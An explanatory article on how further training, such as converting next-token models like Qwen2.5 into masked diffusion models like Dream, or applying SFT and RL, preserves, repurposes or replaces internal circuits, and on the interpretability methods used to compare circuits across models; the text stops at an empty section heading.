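# When a new training objective replaces a model's internal mechanisms and when it reuses them

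## Training objectives and the mechanisms inside a language model

Developers train a large language model in stages. Each stage has its own objective, a quantity that training pushes up or down, such as the probability of the next word in a text or a reward for a correct answer. The weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model computes, carry over from one stage to the next, so every stage after the first starts with a network that already has mechanisms for copying names, comparing numbers or continuing a list. Training on a new objective may leave those mechanisms unchanged, put them to another use, or replace them.

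In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) retrained Qwen2.5-7B, a finished model that produces text from left to right by predicting the next word, to fill in blanks anywhere in a passage. The resulting model, Dream 7B, kept much of Qwen's ability, scoring 69.5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with Qwen's 71.9. Similar scores do not show whether the two models reach their answers in the same way. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, examined this for Qwen and Dream, and for LLaMA-2-7B and DiffuLLaMA, the fill-in-the-blank model derived from it. They start from the observation that a new training objective does not by itself guarantee a new internal mechanism.

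### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long vector of numbers for each position in the text, which at first encodes little more than the token at that position. Each of the model's layers (GPT-3 has 96) then adds to this vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

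Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. Each layer has an attention module followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a normalisation step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

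$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output has joined it. Because the contributions simply add up, researchers can take one of them out and observe what changes. The additive form also means that whatever an early layer writes stays available until a later component cancels it. Each component can write to its own small part of the stream without disturbing the others. That leaves room for a new mechanism to grow beside an old one, and for an old one to go on running after nothing depends on it.

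Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. An attention module contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three vectors from the stream at every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

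with $d$ the length of the query. It then adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at position $i$. An attention mask fixes which positions $j$ may take part. Next-token models use a causal mask, which admits only position $i$ itself and those before it, while fill-in-the-blank models generally use bidirectional attention, which admits them all. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result again. Barez and colleagues associate MLPs mainly with transforming features and retrieving facts.

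A circuit is a small set of these components, and the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. It is a partial description, and Barez and colleagues caution that an analysis may find one real causal pathway but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

### The induction circuit

The standard example of a circuit is one that completes repeated sequences. Suppose a story introduces a character by the invented name Ada Quillon and, a page later, reaches "Ada" again. The earlier passage links the two names, while the training data does not. The text has the form A B … A, and the circuit raises the probability that B comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines the circuit's central component, the induction head, by two properties on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed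 the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output raises that token's logit (copying).

One head cannot do this alone. At the start, the vector at B encodes only B and the vector at the second A encodes only A, so a query and a key have nothing to match on. For that reason, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the circuit needs two layers. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the computation into five steps:

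1. In the earlier layer, a "previous-token head" at the position of B attends to the token before it, which is A.
2. That head copies A into the residual stream at B. The vector there now encodes both the token B and the fact that A came before it.
3. In the later layer, the induction head forms its query at the second A from the token A itself. At B, it forms its key from what the previous-token head wrote, and its value from the token B.
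4. The query for A matches the key for "A came before", so the head attends to B.
5. The head copies B to the output, and the logit of B rises.

Elhage and colleagues describe the mechanism as a key computed from tokens shifted one place back. Real models usually have several heads in each role.

If the account is right, removing the previous-token heads should disable the induction heads that depend on them. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested this by ablation, which means switching off components to see what the model loses. When eight previous-token heads were removed from Pythia 1B, its accuracy on synthetic repeated sequences fell from 4.05% to zero. With a matched set of random heads removed instead, it was 4.40%. OLMo 1B showed the same pattern. The control was less clean for OLMoE, because removing random heads also lowered accuracy, from 4.8% to 1.3%, though removing previous-token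 heads lowered it further, to 0.3%. All these baselines are low, so partial damage would be hard to detect. Olsson and colleagues also argue that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context, but their evidence for this larger claim is strong and causal only in small attention-only models, and mainly correlational in large ones.

### Four objectives

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so as to lower a loss. Let $x^1, \dots, x^N$ be the tokens of a text and $p_\theta$ the probabilities that the model assigns. Next-token prediction, the objective of ordinary pretraining, has the loss

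$$L_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x^n \mid x^1, \dots, x^{n-1}).$$

The training loss includes every token, and the model predicts each one using only the tokens before it. People wrote most of the text, which includes web pages, books, papers and code.

For masked prediction, the training procedure draws a rate $t$ between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a [MASK] symbol with probability $t$. The model has to recover the hidden tokens from the corrupted text $x_t$:

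$$L_{\text{mask}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{n\,:\,x_t^n=\text{MASK}} \log p_\theta(x^n \mid x_t)\right].$$

Only the masked tokens count toward the loss, and the model can use the visible context on both sides of them. The factor $1/t$ compensates for the small number of scored tokens when the masking rate is low. Ye and colleagues give this as the basic form of the loss and then refine the weights for Dream. Because training covers every rate up to $t = 1$, the finished model, called a masked diffusion model, can start from a row of [MASK] symbols and fill it in over several steps.

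Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. With $x$ now a prompt and $y$ the response to it, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{n} \log p_\theta(y^n \mid x, y^1, \dots, y^{n-1}).$$

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes SFT as next-token loss on pairs of prompts and responses. The loss has the same form as in pretraining, but the text is different and the loss may cover only part of it. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), for instance, the prompt stays in the model's input but is excluded from the loss. The responses come from a source other than the model being trained, today often another model. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the SFT data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. SFT can also use masked prediction.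 Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Dream by masking tokens only in the response.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes the training text itself. It samples a response $y$ to a prompt, a reward function $r$ grades the response, and training raises the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(x,y)]$. In its simplest form, the loss for one sampled response is

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\,a(y)\sum_{n} \log p_\theta(y^n \mid x, y^1, \dots, y^{n-1}),$$

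where the weight $a(y)$ is positive for responses that did better than average and negative for those that did worse. Apart from this weight, the expression is the SFT loss.

*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a typical reinforcement learning (RL) set-up. At each training step, the model samples 16 solutions to each of 128 problems. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct, 1.1 if the answer is also in the requested format, and 0 otherwise. The training method, GRPO, compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem. If 4 of the 16 solutions get 1 and the rest get 0, the average is 0.25, so before rescaling the successful solutions have a weight of +0.75 and the failures −0.25. If all 16 get the same reward, every weight is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Each batch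 of solutions is used for only one update, so training stays on-policy, meaning that the solutions always come from the current version of the model. The set-up omits the penalty that many RL recipes place on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model.

| Objective | Tokens that count in the loss | Author of those tokens | Visible context |
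|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | All | Mostly people | Earlier tokens |
| Masked prediction | Hidden tokens | Mostly people | Unmasked tokens on both sides |
| SFT | Response | People or another model | Prompt and earlier response tokens |
| RL | Response, weighted by reward | The model itself | Prompt and earlier response tokens |

The last two rows describe a next-token model.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the standard order after pretraining as instruction tuning, then training a reward model on human judgements, then RL and related methods. Developers can skip the reward model when a fixed rule can check the answer, as in mathematics. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training for the Olmo 3 models. They were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on a further 100 billion tokens rich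 in mathematics and code, and then trained to handle long documents. SFT followed, then training on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally RL with checkable rewards. The first three stages share one objective and differ in their data. The second already included instructions and reasoning traces, so the boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning is less sharp than the formulas suggest.

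### Five possible outcomes

Suppose a model has a working induction circuit and its developers train it further on any of these objectives. Five things can happen to the circuit. The examples below are invented to clarify the terms.

The circuit is *preserved* if the same components still perform the same functions. The old previous-token heads still record which token came before B, and the old induction heads still find B and copy it. The circuit is *supplemented* if it still works but now includes new components. For example, a model that learns to fill in blanks might add heads that record the token to the right of each position, so that a match on either side can help identify the missing token.

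A part of the circuit is *repurposed* when it starts contributing to a different behaviour. For example, after chat training, the previous-token heads could write the same information as before, while a new head uses it to detect the first word after the marker that opens a reply. The previous-token heads may still serve induction too, so the labels apply to one component and one behaviour at a time rather than to a whole model.

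In a *dormant* circuit, the heads still match and copy, but the result no longer affects the output in ordinary use. Training that penalises repetition could produce this if a later MLP learned to cancel the boost to B. The circuit would remain in the weights, and a small further change might restore its effect.

The circuit has been *replaced* if the model still predicts B but relies on different components, and the old ones no longer produce the behaviour. This is possible even for something as simple as induction. Elhage and colleagues point out that models whose residual stream contains position information can use a second algorithm, in which one head finds the earlier A and copies its position, and a later head attends to the next position.

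A model can give the same answer to the same text whether training preserved, supplemented or replaced the original circuit, so distinguishing these cases requires measurements inside the network.

### Why the objective rarely changes alone

When a circuit differs before and after a change of objective, the difference is hard to attribute to the objective alone, because much else changes with it. Kong and colleagues note that Qwen and Dream differ in objective, input format, data and the course of optimisation, so they attribute their findings to "holistic adaptation" rather than to any single factor. Dream's conversion used 580 billion tokens from public datasets, and some of the difference between the two models might have appeared if Qwen had continued to train on next-token prediction with that text.

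The attention mask usually changes too, and this has effects of its own. *PreDiff-LM* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) converted GPT-2 Medium to masked prediction twice, with the same initial weights, data and 90,000 training steps. One version used bidirectional attention everywhere. The other kept causal attention within the prompt and used bidirectional attention only for the text to be filled in. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), was 34.1 for the fully bidirectional version and 28.7 for the other. These scores measure output quality, but a change that affects the output this much could well affect the circuits behind it.

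Models trained to recover masked tokens can differ in the position from which they make the prediction. A next-token model predicts each token from the vector one position to the left. Ye and colleagues kept this offset in Dream, whereas *BYOD* (2026), a low-cost conversion method, drops it and predicts a masked token from the vector at its own position. On the text A B … A [MASK], a model with the offset predicts from the second A, where the induction head has the token it needs for its query. Without the offset, the model predicts from the [MASK] position, whose vector initially contains no information about A, so another head must bring that information there before the induction head can find the match. In this case, only Dream's recipe lets the old circuit continue unchanged.

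Learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, can also affect how much of a model's earlier knowledge survives. Ye and colleagues found that too high a rate quickly degraded the left-to-right knowledge in the inherited weights, while too low a rate hampered learning of the new task. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) reports that switching objectives directly often makes training unstable and severely damages earlier knowledge. Its conversion therefore proceeds in phases, starting with a gradual increase in the length of the block that the model fills in at once. BYOD freezes all the original weights and trains only small add-on matrices, so the inherited network remains intact. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a conversion that uses random tokens instead of [MASK] symbols and less than a tenth of the original model's training tokens. The converted model can still generate text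 from left to right with only a minor loss of quality. This may not be due to the objective, since the conversion was short and kept causal attention for the prompt, which could also explain the result.

Comparisons of SFT with RL also mix the effect of the objective with the effects of other training settings. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for SFT and 10⁻⁵ for RL, a thirtyfold difference, and applied a KL penalty only during RL. If RL then disturbs fewer circuits than SFT, the smaller learning rate could explain it, as could the reward or training on text the model generated.

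Small models allow more tightly controlled experiments. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained next-token and masked models that differed only in objective and attention mask, with the same architecture, data and recipe. They found that the masked models develop an induction circuit that works from both sides. But they trained each model from scratch, so their experiment doesn't show what happens to an existing circuit when the objective changes. The natural control for testing this is a copy of the original model that continues training on the new data with its old objective, for as long as the converted model. Yao and colleagues trained such a copy, which reached a perplexity of 18.9, much better than their converted model, but they compared only the two models' outputs and not their circuits.

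## How researchers measure whether a mechanism has changed

Comparing two models' circuits takes more work than comparing their outputs, because researchers first have to find the circuit in each model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), a circuit-finding method that many later comparisons use.

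### Scoring connections with EAP-IG

EAP-IG treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output from the residual stream. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, has 32,491 edges.

The method requires a model, a measure of its output, and pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. In a standard task called indirect object identification (IOI), a clean prompt might be "After Priya and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", and the correct next word is "Priya". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "Tom" with "Lena", which makes "Priya" and "Tom" about equally likely. A suitable measure is the logit of "Priya" minus the logit of "Tom".

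The direct way to test an edge is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces the signal on that one edge with the signal from the corrupted prompt, and records how far the measure falls. Doing this for every edge is slow, so EAP-IG estimates all the effects together. The score of the edge from node $u$ to node $v$ is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)}{\partial i_v},$$

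where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $e$ and $e'$ are the two prompts' token embeddings, $i_v$ is the input to $v$, and $L$ is the measure with its sign reversed. The bracket gives the change in the signal. The rest gives the sensitivity of the loss to what $v$ receives, averaged over $m$ points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Hanna and colleagues use five points. An earlier version of the method used only the clean prompt, where the sensitivity can be close to zero even though replacing the signal would change the answer. After scoring, the researcher keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

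If a head's output is the same on both prompts, the bracket in the formula is zero and so is the head's score, however much the task depends on it. In the example above, EAP-IG would probably miss a head that detects that some name should come next. EAP-IG also scores edges one at a time, so when two heads do the same job, both can get low scores because each can compensate for the loss of the other. The scores are also only estimates of true patching effects. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the two, but with the logit difference as the measure, their EAP-IG circuits for IOI recovered only about 60% of the model's performance. Circuits built from true patching scores soon passed 80%.

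The same scores show where in the network the computation sits. If $A_\ell$ is the total score of the components in layer $\ell$, the attribution depth is

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell A_\ell}{\sum_\ell A_\ell}.$$

If layer 4 has three-quarters of the total and layer 20 has the rest, the average depth is 8, even though layer 8 contributes nothing. Depth is therefore a coarse summary, but it can be more stable than a list of edges. When Kong and colleagues varied the number of edges they kept from 50 to 1,000, the broad pattern of depths stayed the same, while the exact edges and the overlap between models changed.

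### Testing a circuit by ablation

High scores make an edge a candidate, and ablation tests whether the candidates matter. One test keeps the circuit and disables everything outside it. Let $b$ and $b'$ be the whole model's results on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $c$ its result on the clean prompts with only the circuit intact. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{c - b'}{b - b'},$$

which equals 1 when the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. Without this check, a difference between two circuits may only mean that the method found a poor circuit in one of the models. Kong and colleagues are careful on this point: they describe their sets of 1,000 edges as summaries of the strongest connections, not as complete circuits.

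The result of the check depends on which connections are kept with the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including those the method did not select. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with keeping only the selected connections and found that the looser test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

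The opposite test removes the circuit and leaves the rest. Removing any large set of components damages a model, so this test needs a random set of equal size for comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, match the random set in its mix of heads and MLPs too, and define

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set removed}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact model})}.$$

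Suppose a model scores 90% when intact, 72% without the random set and 27% without the circuit. The circuit's necessity is then (72 − 27)/90 = 0.5, which excludes the 18 points that the model also loses from random damage.

Researchers also have to choose whether to replace the missing signal with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on a corrupted prompt. Zero may lie far outside the values that later layers normally receive. The choice made little difference in Li and Subramani's removal tests, where the accuracy losses from using zeros and averages had a correlation of 0.97. It mattered more when Bayat Makou and colleagues disabled everything outside the circuit, which is most of the network. Their larger models fell to near chance when the disabled parts were set to zero.

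A researcher can test whether later training has replaced a circuit by removing the old circuit's components from the new model. If the behaviour disappears, it still depends on them. If it survives, the result is harder to interpret, since backup heads may have taken over only because the components were removed. Removal also can't distinguish a dormant circuit from one that no longer exists, because the output stays the same either way.

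### Counting the edges two models share

The usual measure of edge overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in either set. If two models each keep 1,000 edges and share $s$ of them, then

$$J = \frac{s}{2000 - s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{2000J}{1 + J}.$$

Kong and colleagues report $J = 0.193$ for Qwen and Dream on IOI, which means about 324 shared edges. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, $J$ is 0.008, or about 16 shared edges. $J$ is lower than the plain share of edges in common. When a third of the edges are shared, $J$ is about a fifth.

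These numbers should be compared with chance. Two random sets of 1,000 edges from GPT-2 small would share about 31, which is 1,000 × 1,000 / 32,491. A model of Qwen's size has hundreds of thousands of edges, so two random sets would share only one to three, and even 16 is more than that. But it is easy to exceed uniform chance, because some edges, such as the one from the input to the first MLP, are important for many tasks.

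Two circuits can share many attention heads by chance. Suppose a model has 400 heads, the old circuit contains 60 of them, and the circuit found after training contains 200. A random set of 200 heads would include about 30 of the original 60, or half of the old circuit. If the researcher finds 40, or two-thirds, that is only ten more than expected by chance. An excess of ten is unlikely to be luck, since the standard deviation is about 3.6, but it is only a third of the way from chance to complete retention. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) reports that about two-thirds of a base model's circuit heads remain active after training on a stronger model's reasoning. Interpreting that fraction requires knowing how many heads the new circuit has in total.

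Giving both models the same number of edges avoids this problem but can make a supplemented circuit look partly replaced. Suppose training leaves a 1,000-edge circuit intact and adds 300 edges with higher scores. The new edges push 300 old ones out of the top 1,000, and $J$ falls to 700/1,300, or 0.54, although the old circuit still works.

### How much circuits vary when the model stays the same

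The overlap between two circuits can be expected to fall between the level chance would produce and the level found when both circuits are extracted from one unchanged model, which is often well below 1. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this upper level on three small models and three tasks. They made 100 versions of each dataset by drawing prompts with replacement, then extracted a circuit using each version. The circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.561. At that level, two circuits of 1,000 edges would share about 719 edges, and each would have 281 that the other lacked, with no training in between.

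Much of this variation comes from differences between individual prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured edges' effects in GPT-2 small exactly, rather than estimating them from gradients, an edge's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. Estimates from an earlier method, plain edge attribution patching, often varied by more than their average. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise, but a sharp cut-off decides which edges are included, so small differences in score can still produce different circuits. The figure of 0.561 may exaggerate the problem for larger circuits, because the circuits in one of the three models had at most 33 edges, and a few borderline edges could shift the index a lot.

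The procedure's settings also affect which circuit it finds. On one task, changing how it combined scores and patched edges produced a circuit whose index against the typical circuit was only 0.086. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

A better score can remove some of the noise. EAP-IG multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in an activation, as if the activation moved at a constant rate between the two prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weight the sensitivity at each step by how far the activation $a$ actually moves in that step:

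$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right),$$

where $M$ is the output measure and $x^0, \dots, x^K$ are evenly spaced points from the corrupted input to the clean one. Across four models and three tasks, circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped at least as much under this score as under EAP-IG, and often more.

Wu and colleagues also found variation that better estimates would not remove. They extracted a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small on a subject-verb agreement task, and the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing had much less effect, with a mean index of 0.799, but they averaged over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the verb task. A model may use different circuits for different wordings,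 and averaging over a dataset can hide these differences.

To compare a model before and after training, researchers should give both versions the same prompts and repeat the extraction with fresh samples. The overlap between the two models is informative only when compared with the overlap between repeated extractions from the same model. Kong and colleagues changed the same words for both models in each pair and kept the positions of the [MASK] symbols fixed. They also resampled prompts, which gave an interval of 0.174 to 0.214 for the overlap index between Qwen and Dream on IOI. This interval shows the uncertainty in the overlap between the two models, not the overlap between two circuits taken from Qwen alone. Park and colleagues used different prompts for the two models they compared, with the base model's clean example serving as the reasoning model's corrupted example. Some of the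 difference between those circuits may therefore come from the text.

### Circuits for different tasks overlap too

High overlap is also ambiguous, because some components are important for almost any task. Li and Subramani studied this with six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. They took the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 prompts per task, and defined the task's circuit as the components that were in that top 10% for at least half of the prompts.

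At the level of heads and whole MLPs, the circuits were consistent, with the task circuit typically covering 88.6% of the circuit for a single prompt. But the task circuit was hardly specific to its task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. Addition was a partial exception, because the components in its circuit that were absent from another task's circuit mattered far more for addition than for the other tasks.

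Individual MLP neurons showed the reverse pattern. A task depended on its own neurons 29.4 points more than on another task's neurons, but its circuit covered only 3.9% of the neurons that were important for a single prompt. Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features in one model, and these behaved much like neurons.

If a fine-tuned model still uses most of the same attention heads and MLPs for a task, this may be only because every task needs them. A better test is whether the circuits for one task before and after training overlap more than the circuits for two unrelated tasks in a single model. The edges between components may distinguish tasks better than the components themselves. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that for most pairs of tasks, edge overlap was often only 0.05 to 0.15, while component overlap was at least 0.25.

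The overlaps below come from different models, circuit sizes and methods, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

| What differs between the two circuits | Unit | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt sample (Méloux and colleagues) | Edges | 0.56 |
| Prompt sample (Bayat Makou and colleagues) | Edges | 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model |
| Task (Li and Subramani) | Heads and MLPs | 0.56 |
| Attribution method (Li and Subramani) | Heads and MLPs | 0.23 |
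| Qwen or Dream, IOI (Kong and colleagues) | Edges | 0.19 |
| Qwen or Dream, Countdown (Kong and colleagues) | Edges | 0.01 |

The attribution methods row compares EAP-IG with relevance patching, which computes sensitivity differently. In Li and Subramani's experiments, changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Overlap between two models' circuits therefore means little unless the researcher used the same method on both models.

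### The same heads can do a different job

Even a reliable overlap score cannot show whether training preserved a circuit or repurposed it. For example, a circuit might compare two numbers and output the larger. Training could make it output the smaller one by reversing the sign of what the last head writes. The heads and edges would be the same, and because researchers rank edges by absolute score, $J$ could still be 1.

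Different edges can also do the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed this with the copying task that induction heads perform. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens that were rare, common or in between. Circuits for rare and common tokens differed somewhat more than circuits extracted repeatedly for one kind of token, which could suggest separate mechanisms. But when the researchers took the edges that appeared for only one kind of token and added them to the edges that all the circuits shared, performance on the other kinds of token improved 81% to 97% as much as performance on that kind. For comparison, they trained small models to use two different rules and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. The same tests detected the difference in these models.

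A useful test is to run one model's circuit in the other model's setting. Hanna and colleagues did this across tasks. A circuit for naming a word's category and a circuit for naming a capital's country had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two versions of a number-comparison task had a similar overlap, 0.64, but each worked well on the other version.

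In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested whether a mechanism in one model still works in its fine-tuned versions. They found 72 heads that LLaMA-7B uses to track which object is in which box, then kept only those heads active in three fine-tuned versions of the model. The heads recovered most of each version's accuracy, while random sets of equal size recovered almost none. The old heads are therefore still enough for most of the task, though the fine-tuned models may also use other components. The test could not detect changes in the MLPs because the researchers left them all in place.

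To learn what an attention head does, Prakash and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as the name of a box or its position in the text. They patched activations from one prompt into a run on the other and checked whether the answer followed the name, the position or the object. If a head passes on position information both before and after training, that is much stronger evidence of preservation than overlap alone. This test can only identify roles that the researcher thought to include.

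### Patching activations from one model into another

Prakash and colleagues also introduced cross-model activation patching, which runs two models with the same architecture on the same prompt. The researcher records the output of an attention head in the fine-tuned model and inserts it at the same place in the base model. If the base model's accuracy rises, fine-tuning has improved that head's output in a way the base model's later layers can use. Repeating this for each group of heads shows which step of the mechanism has changed.

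If patching a component from the trained model into the base model doesn't improve accuracy, training may have left that step unchanged, or it may have changed how the model encodes the information, so that the base model's later layers can't use it. Patching a late head can also raise accuracy even if all the improvement happened in earlier layers, because the head may only carry the finished answer.

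### Steering one model with another's direction

Steering moves a direction between models instead of a complete activation. The researcher finds a direction $d$ that training has strengthened and adds it to the original model's residual stream $x$:

$$x' = x + \alpha d,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, did this with several directions at once to see how much of the effect of RL they could reproduce in the base model. They tried a range of strengths and compared the results with random directions, because any large addition disturbs a model.

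If steering the base model along a direction reproduces the trained model's behaviour, the base model could already respond to that direction. This is evidence that training reused existing mechanisms, but it shows only that the direction is sufficient, and the trained model may produce the behaviour in another way. Subtracting the direction from the trained model tests whether that model depends on it. The conclusion also depends on how outputs are scored. Du and colleagues scored correct answers separately from correctly formatted ones and found that steering mainly affected the format. A single score that required both would have made the change in formatting look like an improvement in mathematics.

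### Describing both models with the same features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The version that Du and colleagues used first standardises the activation, giving $\tilde{x}$, and then computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\tilde{x} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

TopK keeps the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices so that $\hat{x}$ is close to $\tilde{x}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the entries of $z$ are the strengths of the features in a particular activation.

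Training a separate SAE for each model gives dictionaries that researchers cannot compare directly, because the order of the features is arbitrary. Feature 50 might stand for line breaks in one and for units of measurement in the other. Du and colleagues avoid this by pooling activations from the base model and every checkpoint, training one SAE on all of them, and then freezing it. For each feature $f$ they compute the drift

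$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0),$$

the change in its average strength from the start of training to the end.

Because drift is based on averages, it can miss a change in how a feature is used. It is zero if the feature becomes active on different prompts but equally often and equally strongly. The fixed dictionary can also falsely suggest change. If training rotates the direction for a concept, one feature may fade while another grows, even though the concept has the same role as before. Features also describe only the activations at one layer, not the computation that produced them.

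A crosscoder handles rotation better. It uses one set of feature strengths for both models but learns a separate direction vector for each feature in each model. A shared feature then has a vector of substantial length in both models, while a feature that only one model uses should have a vector close to zero in the other. However, the penalty that keeps features sparse can shrink a weak but real vector to zero, so researchers still need to check the original model's activations for any feature that seems new.

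### Comparing layers and weights

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers without looking for features or circuits. The researcher gives both models the same $n$ texts and puts the activations of one layer from each model into matrices $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each text and each column shifted to have an average of zero. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

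where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when texts with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other, and it stays the same if one model's activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled.

CKA depends most on the directions in which activations vary most. A small but important direction, such as one that triggers a particular behaviour, can change with almost no effect on CKA. Random differences between training runs, on the other hand, can lower CKA considerably. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) compares two masked models trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds. The two models' divergence, defined as 1 − CKA, was 49.7%, compared with about 56.5% between models with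 different training objectives. Without the seed comparison, the full 56.5% would seem to result from the change in objective.

Circuit studies need this control as well. Training two copies of a model further on the same objective with different seeds shows how much circuits change by chance. CKA cannot show whether a change in some layers causes a benefit. To test this, Touchent and de la Clergerie also froze those layers during one phase of training and checked whether the benefit disappeared.

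The simplest comparison needs no prompts at all. For a weight matrix $W$ that training has turned into $W'$, the relative weight difference is

$$\frac{\lVert W' - W\rVert_F}{\lVert W\rVert_F}.$$

Comparing a model's weights before and after training shows where they changed most, but not how those changes affect what the model computes. For example, doubling the matrix that produces an attention head's values and halving the one that writes its output changes the first by 100% and the second by 50%, but the head still computes exactly what it did before. A much smaller update can alter behaviour on most prompts if it lies along a direction that most prompts activate.

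## Converting next-token models into masked diffusion models

According to *dQwen3.5* (2026), developers convert finished next-token models because training a masked diffusion model from scratch costs substantially more than training a comparable next-token model. One exception is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that learned masked prediction from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Dream was converted from Qwen using about a quarter as many tokens, on top of the 18 trillion used to train Qwen. It beat LLaDA on every benchmark that Ye and colleagues ran on both. In a more controlled comparison, *SDAR* (2025) used 100 billion tokens to adapt both next-token and masked diffusion models to a hybrid format that fills in text block by block. The next-token models were consistently the better starting point.

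The old weights are clearly useful, but a converted model could reuse Qwen's vocabulary and factual knowledge and still develop new circuits for many tasks.

### The conversion recipe

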